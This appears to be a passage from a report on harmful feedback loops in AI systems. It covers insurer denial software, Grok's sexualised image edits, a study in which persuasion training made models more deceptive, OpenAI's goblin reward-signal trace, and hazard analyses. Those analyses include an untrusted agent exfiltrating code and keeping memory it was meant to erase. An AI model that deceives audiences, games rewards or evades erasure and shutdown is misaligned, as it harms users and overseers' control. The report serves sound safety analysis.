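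UnitedHealth denies that it used the program, or encouraged staff to use it, to refuse care. It told STAT that physicians make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. According to naviHealth, the 1% target was one of several performance measures and didn't apply to individual patients. But the company's physicians could act only on the cases and evidence they received, and staff with a tight target had less reason to argue for a longer stay. This pressure adds to automation bias, because a case manager who recognizes a bad prediction may still follow it to meet the target.

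The target can also hide the program's mistakes. Suppose the ten patients with 100 predicted days need 120. If staff meet the target, the records show stays of 101 days, and the predictions seem to be off by only 1%. A new version trained on those records would learn to predict about 101 days, which would be an outcome loop. naviHealth said its database includes the care of other patients with similar insurance but declined to describe its sources fully, so it isn't clear whether this loop occurred.

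Even the older records may not have shown what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay also depends on whether patients have family to help them and whether they can afford to pay. A program trained on past lengths of stay can therefore learn that poorer patients need less time, when they actually left because they ran out of money.

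Appeals could have supplied the missing evidence, but few people appeal. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. About 90% of the denials therefore stood. An insurer saves money when nobody challenges a wrongful denial, so it has little financial reason to look for such errors.

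As Potter explains, the 90% error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, a figure from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from this figure how many of the other denials were wrong.

Families of patients filed that lawsuit in November 2023, and the parties are still gathering evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal law displaced several of the claims, but that those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survive. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The March order requires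 the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, though not its source code, and on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators, going back to November 2017.

The order cites *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the families' account, but the figure may include facilities where nH Predict played no part, since UnitedHealth gave evidence that naviHealth doesn't use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial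 case*).

In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed. The court's September *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others, and Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a further scheduling order from 18 September. The court hasn't yet decided whether the program replaced physicians' judgement.

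### Public image requests on X

A platform's design can keep a harmful loop running even when staff have no target to meet and the model isn't retrained. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. A user could reply to someone's picture and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the edited image in the same public thread. Everyone who saw the image could also see how to request one, so Grok's output changed the requests it received next, even though the model stayed the same.

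The increase in Grok's images is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, up from roughly 300,000 in the previous nine days. But X had also just made it easier to edit other people's pictures, and its owner, Elon Musk, had shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. These changes could have caused much of the increase even if nobody had copied a stranger's request.

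Two estimates of how many images were sexualised differ because they counted different things.

| Estimate | Period | Images in total | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 9 days | 4.4 million | at least 1.8 million (41%), women only |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days | 4.6 million | about 3 million (65%), including men and children |

The Center used an AI classifier to help examine a random sample of 20,000 images, then scaled up the result. Chance could shift the 65% by less than a percentage point, so the definition of "sexualised" matters far more. The Center also estimated that 23,000 of all the images appeared to show children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could move it by a fifth in either direction. The Center didn't examine the users' requests, so its total could include invented people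 as well as real women who hadn't consented.

The women in the photographs bore most of the harm, while X gained posts and attention. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but X now charged for the ability. A few days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. By then the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, and the European Commission opened one later that month. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the changes, it still produced sexualised images of people in many cases, including when the reporters said the person hadn't agreed.

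X could have broken the public part of the loop more simply by sending edited pictures only to the person who asked for them. That would have stopped each image from showing other users what they could request, though it wouldn't have protected anyone from the user who made the image.

### What competition rewards

A company that gives up a harmful but effective practice can fall behind competitors that keep using it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it more deceptive. In three simulated markets, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

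For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom compared the messages and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the message most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each person would think of the messages. They then compared the trained model with its original version on about 1,000 new cases and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

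The table shows the results for text feedback. Gains are relative to an even 50% split between the two versions, so a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the choices.

| Market and model | Gain in choices won | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
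| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also became more common with both models, as did posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

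The percentages in the paper's summary sound more dramatic because they are relative. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14% increase for Llama's sales pitches was about three more misleading pitches. The summary pairs that 14% with a 6.3% rise in "sales", but the two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" figure counts choices won in comparisons, not purchases.

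The link between winning and deceiving also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and other basic details. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to what the simulation predicted. But these people didn't receive the products. A real customer who discovers that a case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, which the simulated customers couldn't do. The researchers acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. The experiment also covers only one round of training, so it can't show whether deception would keep growing.

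Still, it shows how competition could trap companies that would prefer to be honest. The gains are relative to a rival, so if every seller trains its model this way, each goes back to winning half of the choices, but the extra misleading pitches remain. A seller that stops on its own loses customers to the others.

### Loops without an owner

In many companies, the people who could fix a harmful loop work in different teams. One team may collect users' ratings, another train the reward model and a third run the product. Each can do its job well while a bias passes through all three. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who worked on separate modules. Many saw the ethical problems as outside their role or beyond their power to change. They thought the people before or after them in the chain were better placed to deal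 with harm.

Staff whose job is to prevent harm often lack the authority to do it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press, and that did not count responsible-AI work when judging staff performance. This is the multitask problem again, since an engineer who spends a month investigating a possible bias has less to show at the next performance review than one who launched a feature.

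*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around launching products, and the benefits of their work were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Objecting to a launch could put their careers at risk, so responsibility that belonged to the company fell on the individuals who were willing to speak up.

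Launch deadlines and reorganisations make feedback loops particularly hard to catch. A bias that returns through retraining may become visible only after several releases, when the people who approved the first one have moved to other projects. A team that compares each release with the previous one can also miss slow growth in the bias, because each increase looks small.

These studies rely on people who agreed to be interviewed, and frustrated staff may be more willing to talk. They cover AI work in general and didn't follow a particular loop through a company. They explain why no one could end up responsible for a loop, but they don't measure how common that is.

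### When companies correct themselves

Firms also have selfish reasons to fix harmful systems, because customers leave, journalists investigate and injured people sue. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth and later sold it, told STAT that using the program to deny care inappropriately would only hurt a company's own reputation.

Good evidence shows that such pressure sometimes works. OpenAI started withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, after users complained loudly. By the time Hill and Valentino-DeVries published their investigation, the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits and had released a model that outside psychiatrists judged safer, begun searching conversations for signs of suicide risk and added alerts for parents. X restricted Grok within about two weeks. naviHealth dropped some of its strict rules on approving care in November 2023, after STAT's reporting and as federal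 scrutiny grew, though the company attributes the change to a routine review. Companies sometimes act before a scandal, too. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job.

In most of these cases, the harm was easy to see, and the people who noticed it could cause problems for the company. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, but someone who buys health insurance may not find out until years later how the insurer treats seriously ill people. One woman whose mother lost her nursing home coverage told STAT that friends were delighted with the same insurer, and that she expected them to stay happy until they needed expensive care.

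Customers can also encourage a company to keep a harmful loop running. Some ChatGPT users missed the warmer model, and OpenAI responded by letting people choose a friendlier personality. That may be harmless for most of them, but it shows that a company can't count on its users to object to a loop that pleases them.

Public pressure can also fade. Since the Senate investigation, UnitedHealthcare and other insurers have said they are making it easier to get approval for care. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) challenged this claim, citing newer reports from the health department's inspector general.

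Liability works best when a company expects to pay for most of the harm. In the chatbot example, an hour of accuracy work saved the company $1,000 and its users $4,000, while an hour of work on usage earned the company $3,000. If the company expects to compensate users for a quarter of their losses, an hour of accuracy work is worth $2,000 to it, still less than an hour of work on usage. Accuracy work is worth more only if the company expects to cover more than half of users' losses. A company is unlikely to expect this when a bias causes harm slowly, because each person may lose little and few can prove that a model was responsible.

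### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to deal with some feedback loops before anyone has proved harm. Article 15(4) covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Their developers must eliminate the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

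The duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. An employer that buys screening software is normally a deployer, with lighter duties such as monitoring how the system works and keeping its logs. It becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the software or substantially changes it. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

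High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it, so Article 15(4) wouldn't usually apply to flattery in ChatGPT or to Grok's replies on X. A developer could also argue that a model which stays fixed between yearly releases doesn't "continue to learn", even if each release trains on data that the last one influenced. Article 10 partly closes this gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence future inputs.

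Under the Act, these duties were originally to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to one in 2026. The duties now begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

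Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

Such an audit gives a number that outsiders can check, which Article 15(4) doesn't. But it measures the tool at one time and doesn't cover where the next round of training data will come from. Suppose a group's ratio is 0.92 in the first audit, 0.88 in the second and 0.84 in the third. Each result passes the four-fifths rule, and only someone who compares all three will see the decline. If the tool also discourages members of the group from applying, the ratio may improve while fewer of them get jobs.

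An audit law also needs enforcement. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the required audits at 391 employers and found only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, and the law leaves employers considerable room to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

A more specific rule can interrupt a loop when a decision is made. Since 2024 the US Medicare agency has told private insurers that they may use a program to predict how long a patient will stay in care, but can't end the care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first. If clinicians do this properly, the records will contain stays longer than the program predicted, and a later version can learn from them. The agency can fine insurers that break the rules, but STAT reported that the fines are usually too small to affect an insurer's finances. A clinician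 who still has to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction would also have a reason to agree with it.

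## Looking for loops before release with hazard analysis

Before releasing a model, a developer can search the design for feedback loops by asking where each output will go, who will act on it and how it could return to the model. Engineers who build aircraft and power plants have long used a similar method called hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system and the organisation around it can cause harm.

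In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied two of these methods to text-to-image systems. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts examine how each step of a process could go wrong. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they map who controls what and identify which decisions or instructions could be unsafe. Engineers developed both methods with physical accidents in mind, and the researchers used them unchanged to see whether they would also reveal social harms.

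Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions about pay, leave and safety. Employees rate the answers, and every month the company's AI team retrains the assistant to give more answers like the highly rated ones.

### Scoring failures with FMEA

FMEA starts with a list of the steps in a process or the functions of a component. For each one, the analysts write down how it could fail, what the effect would be, what could cause the failure and which existing check might catch it. They then score, from 1 to 10, the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

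| | Wrong leave advice | Wrong safety advice |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The assistant answers a question about parental leave | The assistant answers a question about a jammed machine |
| Failure | It agrees with an employee who has misread the rules | It leaves out the instruction to cut the power |
| Effect | The employee misses a deadline and loses weeks of pay | The employee could lose a hand |
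| Cause | Employees gave high ratings to answers that agreed with them | The manual in the document store is out of date |
| Existing check | The AI team looks at the ratings | A supervisor watches repairs |
| Severity | 7 | 9 |
| Likelihood | 6 | 3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 8 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 336 | 108 |

The leave error scores 8 for detection because the ratings are the only check, and they may go up when the assistant agrees with people. The AI team therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on users' approval.

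The ranking is less trustworthy. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nothing in the scale makes it twice as bad, so multiplying the scores treats positions in a ranking as if they were amounts. Suppose the company somehow knew the real figures:

| | Wrong leave advice | Wrong safety advice |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | 20 times a year | Once in 20 years |
| Cost each time nobody catches it | $5,000 | $5 million |
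| Share that nobody catches | 80% | 40% |
| Average cost per year | $80,000 | $100,000 |

The safety error has about a third of the leave error's priority number but does more damage. Small disagreements between analysts can also change the result. If another team gave the leave error one point less on each scale and the safety error one point more, the leave error's number would be 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 and the safety error's would be 10 × 4 × 5 = 200.

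*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further problems with multiplying the scores. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products. A product of 120 can come from 24 different combinations of scores, which may represent very different risks.

The image study's scores show how ranking failures by risk priority number can mislead. Failing to filter sensitive data out of the training set has a severity of 10 but a risk priority number of only 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. A filter that also removes harmless data, leaving the dataset too small, gets 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. A team that followed the ranking would deal with the small dataset before the missing privacy filter. The missing filter scores low because the developers are supposed to check for it before training, so its low rank is only as reliable as that check. A safer rule is to deal with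 every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

FMEA also handles feedback loops poorly. Each row covers one step and has one likelihood score, but the leave error might be rare in the first month and common after ten retrainings. The rating, the retraining and the wrong answer may also end up in three separate rows, with nothing to show that each leads to the next.

### Finding a missing feedback path with STPA

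Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s. It treats safety as a problem of control, because a system can cause harm even when every part works as intended. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
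3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning instructions or decisions that lead to a hazard because someone gives them wrongly, omits them or mistimes them.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, then write safety requirements to prevent it.

For the company's assistant, one loss is employees missing out on pay they are entitled to. A hazard that could lead to this loss is the assistant confirming employees' mistaken beliefs about the leave rules.

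In the diagram for the second step, arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. This table contains the same information:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | The AI team | Sets a target for employee satisfaction | The average rating |
| AI team | The assistant | Retrains it on rated answers | Individual ratings |
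| Assistant | The employee's choice | Gives advice | A rating and the next question |
| Payroll office | The employee's leave | Approves or refuses a request | The employee's form |

The feedback loop runs from the AI team to the assistant, then to the employee, and back to the AI team through the employee's rating. An employee can rate an answer within a minute, but the payroll office might not refuse the request until weeks later. So the payroll office is the first to find out that the advice was wrong, but no arrow runs from it to the AI team.

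The third step takes each control action and checks four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the AI team's retraining, these might be:

| Type of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone omits the action | The team doesn't retrain the assistant when the leave rules change |
| The action itself causes the hazard | The team trains on wrong answers that employees liked |
| The timing or order is wrong | The team trains on ratings before the payroll office has decided the requests |
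| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The team keeps using ratings of answers about the old rules |

The fourth step asks why the AI team would train on wrong answers. The team believes that a high rating means a good answer, and none of the feedback it gets contradicts this. Employees may be rating honestly, the payroll office may be applying the rules correctly, and the training software may be working perfectly. The fault is in how they are connected. A safety requirement can correct it:

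*The AI team must not train on a rating of leave advice until the payroll office has reported whether the resulting request met the rules.*

To meet this requirement, the company's software would have to link each answer to the request that followed. The AI team could then discard high ratings for wrong answers, so those ratings would no longer make the assistant more agreeable. However, the team would have to hold some ratings for weeks before using them.

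Repeating the analysis reveals a gap in the requirement. If the assistant wrongly tells an employee that she isn't entitled to leave, she may never apply, and the payroll office will have nothing to report. Screening software that wrongly rejects job applicants creates the same problem. Someone who knows the rules would also have to check a random sample of the answers that discouraged people from applying for leave.

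### What the methods found in image generators

Rismani and colleagues needed much more information for their study than this invented case required. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries who used image generators. They also interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems, or managed their release, and read public documents about the technology. The lead author then applied both methods to three parts of the process, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

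| Part of the process | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the finished product | 11 | 9 |

These counts can't show which method is better, because the lists overlap, the researchers didn't try to make them complete, and they chose which steps and control actions to examine. The individual findings are more informative.

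One concerns a filter that removes non-English text from the training data, which the researchers took from a public description of the data for Parti, a Google image model. Both methods led them to ask what would happen if the filter also removed English words that are new or used mainly by particular social groups. An image generator trained on the remaining data might not be able to draw what those words refer to, and artists from these groups might stop using it. If the developer later trained on users' prompts, the words would become even rarer in the data because these artists had left. The study doesn't include this last step, which would complete a sampling loop.

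The other two findings, both from STPA, concern relations between teams. In the researchers' diagram, a "responsible ML" team decides what the product team should filter out of the training data. If its requirements arrive too late, the product team can't build the filters in time. The researchers linked this delay to all three hazards they had listed for the data: poor-quality examples, harmful content and a lack of diversity. Their FMEA of the same stage followed the six filtering steps but had no row for communication between the teams.

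They also found a missing feedback path. The product team tunes the image model but never sees the results of the filter that checks finished pictures, because the responsible ML team designed that filter. If the filter blocked most pictures of people in one kind of traditional dress, the product team could go on thinking that the model serves everyone well.

The researchers based these diagrams on interviews, public documents and their own assumptions, and didn't audit a particular company. They compared their lists with research and news reports and believed that several of the problems were new. The problems are therefore worth checking for, but the analysis doesn't show that they happen.

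Rismani and colleagues concluded that FMEA is especially thorough with processes, while STPA directs attention to interactions between people and systems. They suggest starting with STPA because changing how parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a single part.

### Hazards that appear after release

The assistant that a company analyses before release may behave differently after a few rounds of retraining. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests how well STPA handles this and other features of AI by applying it to three systems. The first used a simple statistical model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, the second used reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third generated images for planning films.

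The basic steps worked for all three with some changes, which the researchers set out in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE counts harms such as loss of privacy as losses, along with injury and damage. It also allows a component's role to change. For example, the sepsis program normally advises a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow its advice, the program in effect controls the doctor.

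The change most relevant to feedback loops is in the fourth step, where PHASE asks analysts to consider what happens when retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model does while its safeguards stay the same. For the company's assistant, analysts would ask whether a check that worked for the first version would still work after a year of training on ratings. PHASE also tells analysts to update their work as the system changes.

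The sepsis case shows why an analysis should include how people create the data. One hazard was that the training data could contain information, such as test orders, that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model might then learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of early signs of illness. It could score well on past records and still give doctors no earlier warning. If the model's alerts later led doctors to order the same tests, new records would also contain the effects of the alerts.

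The researchers also taught an early version of PHASE to graduate students and presented it at workshops. They used the feedback to improve the guideline, but this doesn't show whether people find more real hazards with it than without it.

### Analyses of leading AI companies

Researchers have since applied STPA to companies that build the most capable models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) considered a company that uses an AI agent for internal research, doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, and wants to prevent it from sending confidential code to outsiders. From a list of 18 hazards, Mylius followed one in detail and traced the possible causes of four unsafe control actions.

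In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to steal code but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish important research. The monitoring works, but the team lacks the authority to act on what it detects. In another scenario, the software sends a command to erase the agent's memory, but a bug prevents the erasure and no feedback confirms whether it happened. The agent can then retain information its designers assume it has forgotten and carry it into later tasks.

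Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured discussion might miss. That is plausible, but no second team discussed the same case without STPA, so the study can't show how many causes such a team would have missed. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on a similar case. It uses public documents to describe a typical AI developer whose coding agent works on the company's own software.

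| Method | Main question | Example of what it found |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Does the published plan for controlling the system have gaps? | The plan names someone who can expand the agent's use, but nobody who can reduce it |
| STPA | Which control actions could be unsafe, and why? | An order to stop the agent arrives too late because approval or information was slow |
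| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Can ordinary variations in people's work combine to cause harm? | Several safeguards weaken together under the same pressures |

STECA produced about 50 findings on gaps and inconsistencies in the published plans. Some may not be gaps in practice, because a company can assign a responsibility without announcing it.

FRAM revealed a feedback loop in which the agent writes code, people add it to the company's codebase, and the agent reads the codebase before its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation also come to reflect the agent's judgements. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, that mistake can become part of the standard reviewers use to judge new code. An organisation's document store can develop the same problem, but in a codebase the loop also affects the checks meant to catch errors.

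FRAM also showed how safeguards can weaken together. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, so one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If alert fatigue and pressure to work faster cause each check to miss 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through. No check has failed completely, and a manager who looks at only one would see its miss rate triple but wouldn't see the 27-fold rise in errors that get past all three.

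Carlucci and colleagues didn't confirm that these patterns occur inside any company. FRAM is supposed to use observations of how people actually work, but they had only documents about how the work should be done. They also chose not to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood, because public information wasn't enough to estimate either. This makes their list harder to act on than an FMEA table, but it avoids presenting guesses as measurements.

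### How the analyst and employer affect the result

Analysts can find a missing connection only if both ends are in their diagram. If the company's AI team had included only the assistant, its users and their ratings, it could have followed every step of STPA correctly and still overlooked the payroll office, the best source of evidence about wrong advice.

Carlucci and colleagues say that analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The PHASE paper by Rismani and colleagues recommends that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and then compare their lists. For the company's assistant, the group should include payroll staff and employees who have stopped using it.

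Even experts can miss common problems. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to apply FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the nine they missed involved doses that patients never received, the most frequently reported kind of failure. The comparison is small, and staff don't report every incident, but the teams needed other evidence as well as their own experience.

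Likelihood scores can also be poor predictors of which failures staff later report. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, matched 25 incident reports to failures listed in its analysis. Two kinds of failure accounted for four reports each, although both had likelihood scores of only 3 out of 10.

Employers can influence an analysis without asking anyone to change its conclusions. They decide how much time the analysts get, which documents the analysts can see and whether they can question other teams. Pressure to launch quickly can delay the analysis until it is too late to affect the design. In the example, the AI team also has a satisfaction target, so it has little reason to list that target as a possible cause of harm. The company could reduce this problem by letting someone outside the team decide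 what the analysis covers and which findings need a response.

Using language models to do the analysis saves time but adds new risks. Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest scenarios and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards included unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the results. If the tool runs on the same model as the product it analyses, it may share the product's blind spots.

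### Evidence that hazard analysis prevents harm

The best evidence comes from Google, where engineers use STPA to prevent service failures. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, illustrates the method with a 2021 outage. A program monitored how much computing capacity each service used and reduced the allowance of any that seemed to need less. It received a figure that was far too low for one critical service and scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object, but the system didn't notify anyone, and the cut went ahead and caused the outage.

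The program had followed its rules correctly, just as the company's AI team would be following its own if it trained on misleading ratings. Falzone and Sloss say that STPA has since helped Google anticipate similar problems in many other systems. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time, but together they revealed hundreds of scenarios that could have caused trouble, so engineers had a chance to act before an outage.

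A small diagram can be enough to reveal a missing feedback path. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes one with only four boxes. The engineers who drew it saw immediately that one controller wasn't getting the information it needed for its decisions. Holthaus says software developers generally design control paths carefully but spend much less time, if any, on feedback.

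Mylius cites further evidence from Google, a pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to Google's report, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this is a judgement made in hindsight. Klein makes a stronger claim in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, the summary of a conference talk, that a Google team prevented major incidents by using STPA during design.

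All these accounts come from Google's own staff, and none compares similar teams with and without STPA. Some of the hundreds of scenarios might never have led to an outage. Outages are also easier to study than bias, because engineers usually agree on whether and when one began. An assistant that gradually becomes more agreeable may never produce such a clear event.

Hospitals have used FMEA for decades, but there is little evidence of its effect on patients. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies usually recommend improvements but seldom report whether failures became less common. It can also be hard to find time for the method. In the paper's own study, in a Finnish children's department, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the others for lack of time. Google had a similar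 problem, as most people who attended its STPA workshop didn't go on to analyse their own systems.

None of the AI studies here followed a product after release to see which hazards occurred or whether a safety requirement prevented them. A company could start by saving its list of hazards before release and comparing it with what monitoring later finds. For example, it could count how often the payroll office refuses leave after the assistant has told an employee that they qualify. To test whether the safety requirement helps, the company could train two copies of the assistant on the same ratings, apply the requirement to only one, and compare their answers to a fixed set of leave questions every month.

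## Detecting and tracing loops in running systems

Between late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to the models' training, and gives figures for several steps.

### From a word count to a cause

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

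A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the words became more common still, and staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and those who chose "Nerdy" got a model with instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

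(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

That showed where the habit was strongest but not what caused it. The instructions could have contributed by asking for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI then used Codex to compare pairs of reinforcement learning outputs for the same task. Only one output in each pair contained "goblin" or "gremlin", so a difference in topic couldn't explain a difference in reward. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the output with the creature word higher. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, but training on that reward would still make the words more common.

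The developers had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked mentions in both cases during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Staff also searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

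OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI had to instruct Codex not to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

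Some links in this chain have stronger evidence than others.

| Link | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores in paired outputs | – |
| The reward made the words more common | A rise during training | That the reward caused the rise |
| The habit spread to other responses | Similar rises with and without the Nerdy instructions | That the habit transferred from one to the other |
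| Model outputs carried the words into the fine-tuning data | Many examples with the words | That earlier models had written them |
| Those examples strengthened the habit in the next model | More creatures in GPT-5.5 | That the examples caused the increase |

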